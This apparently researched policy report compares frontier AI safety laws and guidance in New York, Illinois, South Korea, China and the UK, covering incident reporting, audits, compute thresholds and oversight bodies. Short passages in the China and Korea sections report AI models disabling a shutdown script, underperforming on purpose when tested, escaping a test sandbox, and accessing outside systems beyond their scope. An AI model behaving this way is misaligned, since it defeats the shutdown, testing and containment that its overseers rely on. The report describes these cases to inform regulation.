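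One of Lapowsky's sources complained that by dropping the distillation clause Hochul had "let China off the hook", since the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reportedly trained models by distillation. The clause was weaker than that suggests, because a company that made only distilled models would have had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million on them in total, which would take 17 models at $6 million each.

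The final law's 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than California's, and it runs from when a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But the law uses California's narrower definition of an incident, so the deadline applies to far fewer events than it would have under the June bill. For example, if thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the final law would not require a report, while the June bill would have required one if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

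Both sets of penalties are small for the richest developers. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum penalty for a repeat violation was 0.06 percent of a year's revenue under the June bill and is 0.006 percent under the final act. Such a company would probably have worried more about the Attorney General's power under the June bill to ask a court to halt a violation. The final act provides only for civil penalties, although it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

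### New York's oversight office

California's reports go to the agency that coordinates disaster response, while New York's go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The department already receives cyber incident reports from the businesses it oversees, and Cooley describes it as an active regulator.

No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's contacts and owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company needs to list only owners of 50 percent or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes.

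The filing requirement is formally a condition on building or operating a model, which neither California's law nor the June bill contained. But a company meets it by filing a statement and paying a fee, and the office cannot reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty under the act. The fees may prove more useful than the disclosures, since they help pay for the office's staff and rise with its costs.

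The office's power to make rules could matter most. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad, and California's agency has nothing similar. The office can issue any rules needed to carry out the act. It may also consider new reporting requirements, for example on what a company learns after an incident. It could therefore fill some gaps in company disclosures without new legislation. It probably could not restore the ban on risky releases, because its additional powers under the act concern reporting and publication.

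New York also has more control over reports on models that companies use internally. A California developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the state, whereas in New York the office has to agree. New York's law is weaker than California's in that it has no whistleblower protections of its own for employees of frontier developers.

Gounardes told City & State New York that he and his colleagues had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Berman and Oberfield concluded that New York's law did not go substantively further than California's. The sponsors are right that the final law goes further than SB 53 on the deadline, penalties for repeat violations and the office. But its limits on what a company may release are no stricter than SB 53's and far weaker than those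 in the bill they had passed.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (Airia, *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, partly because it feared a patchwork of state laws, but its representative told Illinois senators that aligned laws in the three states could "help create a de facto national direction of travel".

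The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said at the signing that the dangers were not theoretical. He cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility. Supporters could point to real harm, but not to a catastrophe on the scale the act defines.

Like New York, Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and makes large frontier developers file ownership details and pay fees. They must renew the filing every year. Unlike New York, Illinois kept whistleblower protections. The filings and fees begin on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

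The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the duty applies. Each developer chooses its own auditor, which must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The Act does not create a state inspectorate or a licence for auditors.

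The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the act on frameworks, public reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The audit does not cover the sections on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, explain any material departure from the requirements, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

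If a company's framework commits it to four tests for weapons-related abilities and a committee's approval before release, the auditor can check whether the company ran the tests and whether the committee could have refused approval. The auditor does not have to judge whether four tests were enough. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged this limit to Dougherty, saying that a company could follow its framework fully and still release something risky.

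TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that Illinois was asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards. The auditor mainly compares a company's conduct with the company's own promises, which weakens the objection, but less so when those promises are vague. In California's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's framework meant, and an auditor would have had to choose between their interpretations.

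To protect the auditor's independence, the act bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, bars fees that depend on the findings, and requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. These rules prevent the crudest abuses, but the company still selects and pays its auditor, and the act doesn't stop it from hiring a more agreeable firm the following year. The act also doesn't require companies to change auditors after a certain period.

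There may be few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act requires.

The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks but could make a complicated technical record hard to check.

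Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company can remove trade secrets and material it needs to withhold for cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed.

It is unclear whether the act ever lets officials obtain the full report. It gives them access on request but allows the same redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to have some. If a company refused to hand one over, it could cite the first clause and the state could cite the second.

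A company that fails to arrange an audit faces a penalty. A critical audit report is not itself a violation, but departing from the framework is, so the report could give the Attorney General evidence that would otherwise stay inside the company. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from self-reporting to verification. That shift will be slow because the act sets a deadline for publishing a finished report but not for finishing it, and the first one may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

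### One text in three states

The laws seem deliberately similar. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes them as apparently "an intentionally coordinated set". According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI calls a national standard built by the states "reverse federalism". Illinois also barred its cities and counties, including Chicago, from adding rules for frontier models.

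Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the US population but 40 percent of the country's AI market, Dougherty reported. Market size matters less than these figures suggest because, as Lapowsky points out, SB 53 places duties on the developer. A state privacy law protects people in that state, and people elsewhere gain little unless their own legislature copies it. Under SB 53, someone in Ohio can read a framework published for California, and a developer is unlikely to run one safety programme for Californians and another for everyone else. Much of SB 53 was therefore national in practice from January 2026.

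The New York and Illinois laws let two more attorneys general enforce similar promises, and they add some stricter terms. A developer that operates in all three states will probably build its procedures around the strictest rule on each subject: New York's wording for the framework, the 72-hour deadline, and the Illinois audit. Latham & Watkins expects companies that are ready for California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, but the frontier safety rules so far are fairly compatible. That could change if New York's new office adds its own reporting rules, or if officials in different states interpret the same words differently.

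The three states share a standard for disclosure. In his comparison for AEI, John Bailey identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core, and credits mandatory transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments. But none of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety, and this is one reason ARI objects to SB 53 as a federal standard.

New York and Illinois also copied California's mistakes. All three laws use the same narrow definition of a reportable incident, and if California widens its definition, the other two will not change with it. More states may soon be in the same position. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on published safety frameworks.

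## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines support for the AI industry, rules for sensitive uses of AI and safety duties for the most powerful systems. It took effect on 22 January 2026, three weeks after California's SB 53. The safety duties start at 10^26 operations of training compute, the figure the US state laws use, but a system must meet two further conditions. When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model in the world met all three conditions.

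### From 19 bills to one act

The National Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it with bipartisan support on 26 December 2024, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law three weeks earlier, and the country was still in a political crisis. The drafters borrowed some concepts from the EU's AI Act. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), later said that the law passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going" (Jie 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

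Much of the Act promotes AI. Of its 46 articles, 17 are in the chapter on developing the technology and the industry (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). They cover training data, data centres, start-ups, skilled workers, regional clusters and expansion abroad. Companies' main duties take up six articles (31 to 36). On the day the Act passed, MSIT (2024) also highlighted the Act's legal basis for a national AI committee and an AI safety institute.

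The Act leaves many details to an enforcement decree. According to the legal publisher Chambers, MSIT published a draft on 8 September 2025 after more than 70 rounds of consultation and said its priority was to promote AI development. A formal comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December, and the decree took effect with the Act. Ministry notices and guidelines rank below the decree. The notices specify how companies must comply, and the law firm Baker Botts describes the guidelines as non-binding.

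### Duties for high-impact uses

The Act classifies an AI system as high-impact if it operates in a listed area and could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add others by decree.

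Companies must check whether their product is high-impact and may ask the minister to decide. If it is, they need plans for managing risks and explaining the AI's results, measures to protect users, and people to supervise the system. They must publish the main points and keep records for five years, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide from the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. They must also try to assess how the AI would affect fundamental rights before putting it into a product (Cooley, 2026). Separate rules require companies to tell users when a service runs on high-impact or generative AI, and to label what generative AI produces.

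These duties depend on what a system does, so a small model that screens job applicants could be high-impact even if a far more powerful chatbot is not. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a powerful system in a listed area could also fall under both sets of rules.

Jie reported that the government said in January 2026 that no domestic service was high-impact. It was referring to fully automated systems that make decisions without human intervention, and gave highly autonomous vehicles as a possible future case. The Act's definition does not mention full automation, and Shin & Kim give recruitment and loan screening as examples of high-impact AI. If a bank's software scores loan applicants and an employee makes the final decision, the bank could reasonably read the Act as covering the software, while the ministry could read it as not covering it.

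### Safety duties for the largest systems

Article 32 is the part of the Act that resembles the frontier laws in the EU and the US states. Korean officials call the systems it covers high-performance AI. A system must meet three conditions at once, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로*, explained for ZDNet Korea:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations in total;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
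- it could have wide and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. It does not need the minister's approval before releasing the system. The duty to reduce risks goes beyond disclosure, but the Act sets no maximum level of risk.

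The third condition makes the rule somewhat circular. A company has to assess its system's risks only if the system could do serious and widespread harm, but the company may not know that until it has done the assessment. The US state laws avoid this problem because their compute threshold applies whether or not the developer thinks its model is harmless.

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk already applied before these safety requirements did, so Korean officials were wrong to describe theirs as the first in the world.

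### Whether any model is covered

In January 2026, the government believed that no model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Training compute alone cannot easily explain this view, because Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok-3 was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government must have doubted such outside estimates or concluded that the models failed one of the other two conditions.

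It does not appear to have named a covered model since then, and its position has become harder to defend. In July, President Lee Jae-myung told ministers to prepare for losing access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and plan intrusions at expert level, according to 서 (2026), in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"*. If training Mythos took more than 10^26 operations, the model seems very likely to meet the other two conditions.

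Korean developers are probably still below Article 32's threshold of 10^26 operations, so for now the article matters mainly for foreign developers. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said at the same meeting that the government was giving each company in its national model programme 753 Nvidia B200 chips, and that a model comparable to Mythos would require about 10,000. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, 753 of them would take more than four years to reach the threshold, while 10,000 would take about 116 days. The companies may have other chips, but the government's allocation alone would not bring them under Article 32 soon.

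### Foreign firms, fines and the grace period

A foreign company without an address or office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year (about $662 million);
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year (about $6.6 million);
- more than one million Korean users a day on average over the last three months of the previous year;
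- an earlier fine for ignoring an order from the ministry.

The dollar figures come from *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters by the US International Trade Administration. The representative submits the company's Article 32 results and acts for it on matters involving high-impact AI. This gives the ministry a contact in Korea for models trained abroad.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. IAPP lists three grounds for it: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A company that skipped its risk assessment under Article 32 would therefore receive an order first and pay only if it ignored the order. SB 53 does not give California's officials the power to issue such orders. But the Korean fine is about one fiftieth of California's maximum, too small to matter to a large developer,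 which would more likely obey to protect its reputation and its relations with the government.

MSIT also promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it generally defers fines and investigations. Shin & Kim say MSIT will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights violations. Ordinary fines are therefore unlikely before 22 January 2027. Jie reported that the government could extend the grace period depending on international standards and market conditions.

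### Guidance and amendments in the first year

The ministry mostly gave advice in 2026. It opened a help desk and published guidelines on five subjects, including how to decide whether a system is high-impact and how to keep advanced AI safe. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reported in October that Amazon's cloud business had praised this approach as a model for other countries. The praise suggests that a large foreign supplier found the Act's burden light in its first year, but it doesn't show whether the Act made anyone safer.

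MSIT's most important step on frontier safety was a draft notice on how to comply with Article 32, which, unlike the guidelines, would be binding. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, described the draft in detail in a filing of 24 August (BSA, 2026). A company would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It would then have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days from the report to explain the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a recurrence.

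The definition of an incident is wider than California's in one respect, because it covers AI failures that actually infringe someone's fundamental rights, as well as those that harm life, physical safety or the public. It still seems to require harm that has already happened, so many near misses would go unreported.

The amendments to the Act that became law were mainly meant to promote AI. The Assembly passed the first on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. It reorganised the national AI committee and, from 21 July 2026, encouraged public bodies to buy AI products and supported people who have difficulty using them, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Another amendment requires organisations to share AI training data they built with government funding, as 이 reported in October in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026).

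Proposals to tighten the safety rules moved more slowly. Members of the Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*), and all nine were still at an early stage in August. One from the conservative People Power Party would let the government designate individual models that seriously threaten national security or public safety and bring them under supervision, as the European Commission can, without waiting for them to meet a fixed set of conditions. A bill from the Democratic Party would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Others would loosen the labelling rules.

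On 21 August the government adopted non-binding national AI ethics principles, as the Act requires. According to *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the principles mention a model that went beyond its intended scope and accessed an outside system during testing. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (김, 2026) reported that in November the national AI committee decided that ministries should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones. The committee made an exception for defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, and plans separate legislation for them.

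### Too heavy or too light

Technology companies and their allies objected to the Act before it took effect. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by the US think tank ITIF, praised the Act's support for data and industrial clusters but criticised its broad definitions, compute threshold and emphasis on paperwork over results. The trade association CCIA (2025) raised concerns about the labelling rules, impact assessments and the process for deciding what is high-impact. Korean companies were still questioning the high-impact criteria six months after the Act took effect, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

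The complaint about cost is weak for Article 32 as long as the government thinks the article covers no model. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, and BSA's best example concerns companies that adapt other companies' models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a Korean firm uses another 1.5 × 10^25 to adapt it, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. If the system also met the other two conditions and the ministry considered the change substantial, the Korean firm would have every duty under Article 32, including assessing risks from training that it did not do and may know little about. The original developer would have no duties under the article, because its own model was below the threshold. BSA reasonably asks the ministry to define a substantial change and to limit the firm's duties to the risks that its changes create.

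BSA also argues that companies may list fewer risks in their assessments if they have to report every one that materialises. It objects to the 24-hour deadline, which is shorter than the usual deadlines in the US state laws. But companies only have to notify the ministry of the incident in the first report, and the full explanation comes later. BSA wanted the ministry to postpone the notice until a study group on reforming the Act had finished. The ministry had launched the group in March with academics, industry associations and civil society organisations, and BSA expected it to consider whether training compute was still a suitable criterion.

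Other critics think the Act protects people too little. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, said in November that it lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident, and for compensating the people harmed, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (김, 2026). Kang also thought it unclear which companies owe which duties, a complaint the industry shares.

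The Act's list of high-impact uses includes hiring but not assigning tasks to employees or managing them. A bill from the small left-wing Progressive Party would add these uses because of the risk of excessive control over workers. Even if the bill passed, a supplier that neglected the new duties would risk only the Act's small fine, and only after disobeying an order.

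## China's rules for AI services and its guidance on frontier risks

China had binding rules for public chatbots in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. The rules deal mainly with the content that services generate for users. Chinese officials have also written in growing detail about AI-assisted weapons and loss of control over AI, but in documents that are not legally binding on companies. Unlike South Korea, China has no statute with safety duties for the largest models.

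### The 2023 measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) with six other agencies. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the text in English. The measures apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through a programming interface that other companies build on. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

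A company that wants to offer a public chatbot has to go through roughly these steps:

1. It gathers training data from lawful sources, respects intellectual property, and gets consent for personal information where the law requires it. If people label the data by hand, the company must write clear rules for them and check samples of their work.
2. It builds the service so that it upholds "Core Socialist Values" and does not produce banned content. The ban covers incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, advocacy of terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The company must also take measures against discrimination.
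3. It prepares user agreements, a complaints channel, privacy protections, labels for generated images and video, and measures to stop children from becoming dependent on the service.
4. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company carries out a security assessment and files its algorithm with the regulator. A general chatbot open to everyone would presumably meet this condition.
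5. After launch, it removes illegal content, retrains the model to correct the problem, and reports the matter to the authorities. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth step as a formal review that a provider must pass before release. If this is right, China controls chatbot releases more tightly than the EU or the US states, where developers decide for themselves whether a model is ready. The measures themselves are less definite, since they require an assessment and a filing but do not mention approval.

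The measures set no fines of their own. Regulators apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and where those laws don't cover a violation, they can issue a warning or order a correction. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which could cost a large company far more than a modest fine. The CAC can also have other agencies take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

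### What the assessment tests for

A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns the general aims of the measures into specific tests. The standard is recommended, so it binds companies only indirectly, by supplying criteria for an assessment that the measures require. According to Zhang and colleagues, it covers training data, evaluation and monitoring after release, and includes numerical thresholds. It lists 31 risks in five areas: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of the service.

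None of the five areas is specifically about weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. The tests may still catch some dangerous answers, because the measures ban content that promotes terrorism or violence. But a model that refuses to praise a terrorist attack might still help a chemist with a difficult step in making a nerve agent, if the question looked like ordinary laboratory work. A tester would have to measure what the model can do, as well as what it refuses to answer, to find that out. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators start requiring evaluations for catastrophic risk.

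### Labels, the Cybersecurity Law and AI companions

The 2025 labelling rules extend the 2023 measures' duty to mark generated content. They are based on a mandatory national standard, which took effect on 1 September 2025 and sets out detailed specifications and procedures, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Labels help people recognise a fabricated video or article, but they offer almost no protection against a model that helps someone build a weapon, since that person already knows the answer came from AI.

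Legislators added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from January 2026. The amendment covers risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, and endorses the use of AI in cyber defence. It creates no new binding obligations for AI developers and does not directly address the use of AI in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. It mainly signals that the government considers the subject important.

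The CAC and four other agencies issued another binding rule on 10 April 2026, covering AI companions and similar services that imitate a human personality. It took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the final version was softer than the draft overall but stricter in protecting children. Like the 2023 measures, the rule applies based on how a service deals with the public, regardless of the model's capability.

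### The governance frameworks

Chinese guidance on catastrophic risk comes mostly from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The second version, from 2025, brought weapons and loss of control into Chinese policy in some detail.

Framework 2.0 lists the danger that terrorists could obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through AI systems that look up documents while answering. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the framework's passage on weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models inevitably absorb knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. One of the framework's remedies is to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data.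 That could make a model less knowledgeable, but it would not stop the model from finding the same material through a search, which is the route the framework describes.

To guard against loss of control, Framework 2.0 recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also grades risks from low to extremely serious, according to how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels. The grades trigger no legal duty, unlike the compute thresholds in the EU and US laws, but ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

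TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is much more specific about loss of control than Framework 2.0. It describes industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of an isolated test environment and intruded into real outside systems. It also lists the possibility that an AI agent with a legitimate task could launch a cyberattack on its own initiative. These reports weaken the case for relying on the emergency switch in Framework 2.0, because a model that can disable the switch is also the one most likely to need shutting down.

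The new version includes safety guidelines for companies that develop models and an appendix on managing agent risks. It calls for work towards shared international principles on catastrophic AI risk, and raises the concern that self-improving AI could develop beyond human control. It also calls innovation the "first priority", and its list of safety risks includes other countries' export controls on chips and software. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a document on AI *anquan* can cover loss of control over models, faulty data labels and trade disputes.

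Framework 3.0 is no more binding than its predecessor. But regulators could still measure companies against it, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A Chinese company that depends on the CAC's goodwill may therefore take the document more seriously than its legal status suggests. Outsiders can't easily tell how much more seriously, because no public record shows how often regulators use it this way.

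### Emergency plans

In February 2025 China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as events that require monitoring and prevention. Two months later President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues take the plan's inclusion of AI as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks.

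TC260 issued more practical guidelines for providers of generative AI in September 2025. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Under the guidelines, a provider should monitor its model's inputs and outputs, preferably in real time, and be ready to act quickly. The incidents covered include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model. But AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, so a company preparing for a model that escapes its control would find general procedures but little about that emergency.

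In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate a user's software, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies because of data security concerns, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important business data. The authorities acted quickly and without a new law, although the agent was already in wide use.

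### Company promises

Seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to test them throughout their life cycle, including with simulated attacks. An updated version in July 2025, which five more companies signed, added a promise to assess "abuse of AI systems in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

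The most detailed Chinese document on these risks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published by the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, also in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should add safeguards and oversight, and "red lines", at which it may have to halt development or withhold the model. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework includes tests for this and similar thresholds for cyberattacks and loss of control. It resembles the frameworks that California requires, but companies can choose whether to adopt it.

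Voluntary promises have a poor record. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. None had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote, and neither had five of the other 17 signatories. In a Concordia AI survey that they cite, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without releasing the results, so a company that discloses little may still have run tests, but nobody outside the company can judge them.

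### New law in 2026

China did not adopt a general AI law in 2026 or, as far as the public record shows, any binding rule on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. The State Council, China's cabinet, had announced by 2024 that it intended to work towards a general AI law (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*). Several groups of scholars have since written drafts. A group at Nanjing University proposed a short law of principles and left the details to later regulations.

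On 31 July a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up work on the AI Law and strengthen risk monitoring, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委* (2026). The agency repeated the promise at a press conference on 3 November. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no unified national law on AI.

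Courts have meanwhile begun to clarify the rules on liability. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which providers of generative AI software are liable for harm only if they were at fault. The official commentary adds that as a system becomes more autonomous, its developers and providers owe more care relative to its users. This gives companies that build agents a reason to be careful, but courts will usually apply the standard only after someone has been harmed.

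China also proposed export controls on AI technology in October. *AI Safety in China* concluded that the controls would not end the release of Chinese open-weight models.

### Content control or protection against catastrophe

Zhang and colleagues argue that the service rules can be read as an early form of catastrophe prevention. The rules bind companies, require an assessment before release, and let regulators inspect training data and suspend a service. A government that wanted to test whether models can help with biological weapons could add those tests to a process that companies already go through. Zhang and colleagues also see the numerical thresholds in the 2025 standard as evidence that regulators are willing to set demanding technical requirements.

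Chinese guidance can also become binding quickly. TC260 published its first framework in September 2024. It published a draft plan for the supporting standards four months later, and the labelling standard was in force by September 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

Political interest in the larger risks has grown too. In July 2026 Xi spoke of AI "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first known use of the phrase specifically about AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. That September, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

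The other reading is that the rules mainly control information, and any protection against catastrophe is a side effect. The condition for a security assessment supports this view. Suppose a company offers a small chatbot to millions of people, and a laboratory gives a few research institutes access to a model with expert skill in virology. The chatbot could influence public opinion, so it needs an assessment and a filing. The virology model would probably need neither, because the laboratory does not offer it to the public.

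Sheehan and Singer conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that privacy, discrimination and effects on workers have been secondary. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, reported in July that Chinese models continued to reflect political and ideological restrictions. The examples of fast rule-making are also consistent with these priorities. Guidance on labels became mandatory within a year, and the new service rule of 2026 covered AI companions, while the passages on weapons and loss of control remained advice.

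It is also unclear how much Chinese leaders worry about the dangers the frontier laws target. DigiChina's contributors could not tell whether Xi's words referred to models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, since "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. The ranking predates the laboratory incidents of summer 2026, and Framework 3.0 suggests that official opinion has since changed.

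The second reading fits current law better. The service rules anticipate some of the harms they target, such as chatbots mass-producing false or politically forbidden content, but they were not written to prevent mass casualties. The frameworks do address such disasters, but they are not binding. Zhang and colleagues propose to close this gap by requiring tests for dangerous capabilities and making frontier developers adopt safety policies with thresholds set in advance. However, if regulators simply added the tests to the existing assessment, a laboratory could still train a dangerous model and use it internally without an assessment, because the 2023 measures apply only once a company offers a service to the public.

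## The United Kingdom, which tests frontier models without a statute

The United Kingdom took up frontier AI safety early but has no law on it. It hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and that year set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests the most capable models. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). AISI usually gets access to new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release, but only because the companies agree to it.

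### A bill promised and postponed

The Conservative government of 2023 relied on persuasion. Days before the summit, it said in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that it had encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised more. According to a briefing by the campaign group ControlAI, Labour's manifesto included a commitment on the safe development of frontier models, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, and the government promised to make AISI a statutory body.

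The bill was then delayed. On 29 October 2025 a witness told a parliamentary committee of a rumour that the consultation would not start until the new year. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. *Fake bridge, real consequences*, a commentary by the communications firm SEC Newgate, reported that ministers had put off regulation in favour of a "comprehensive" bill, which might not appear until mid-2026. A comprehensive bill gives ministers and lobbyists more to argue about than a narrow one, so this plan made further delay likely. More than 100 MPs and peers called for urgent regulation of frontier AI, but no government bill appeared.

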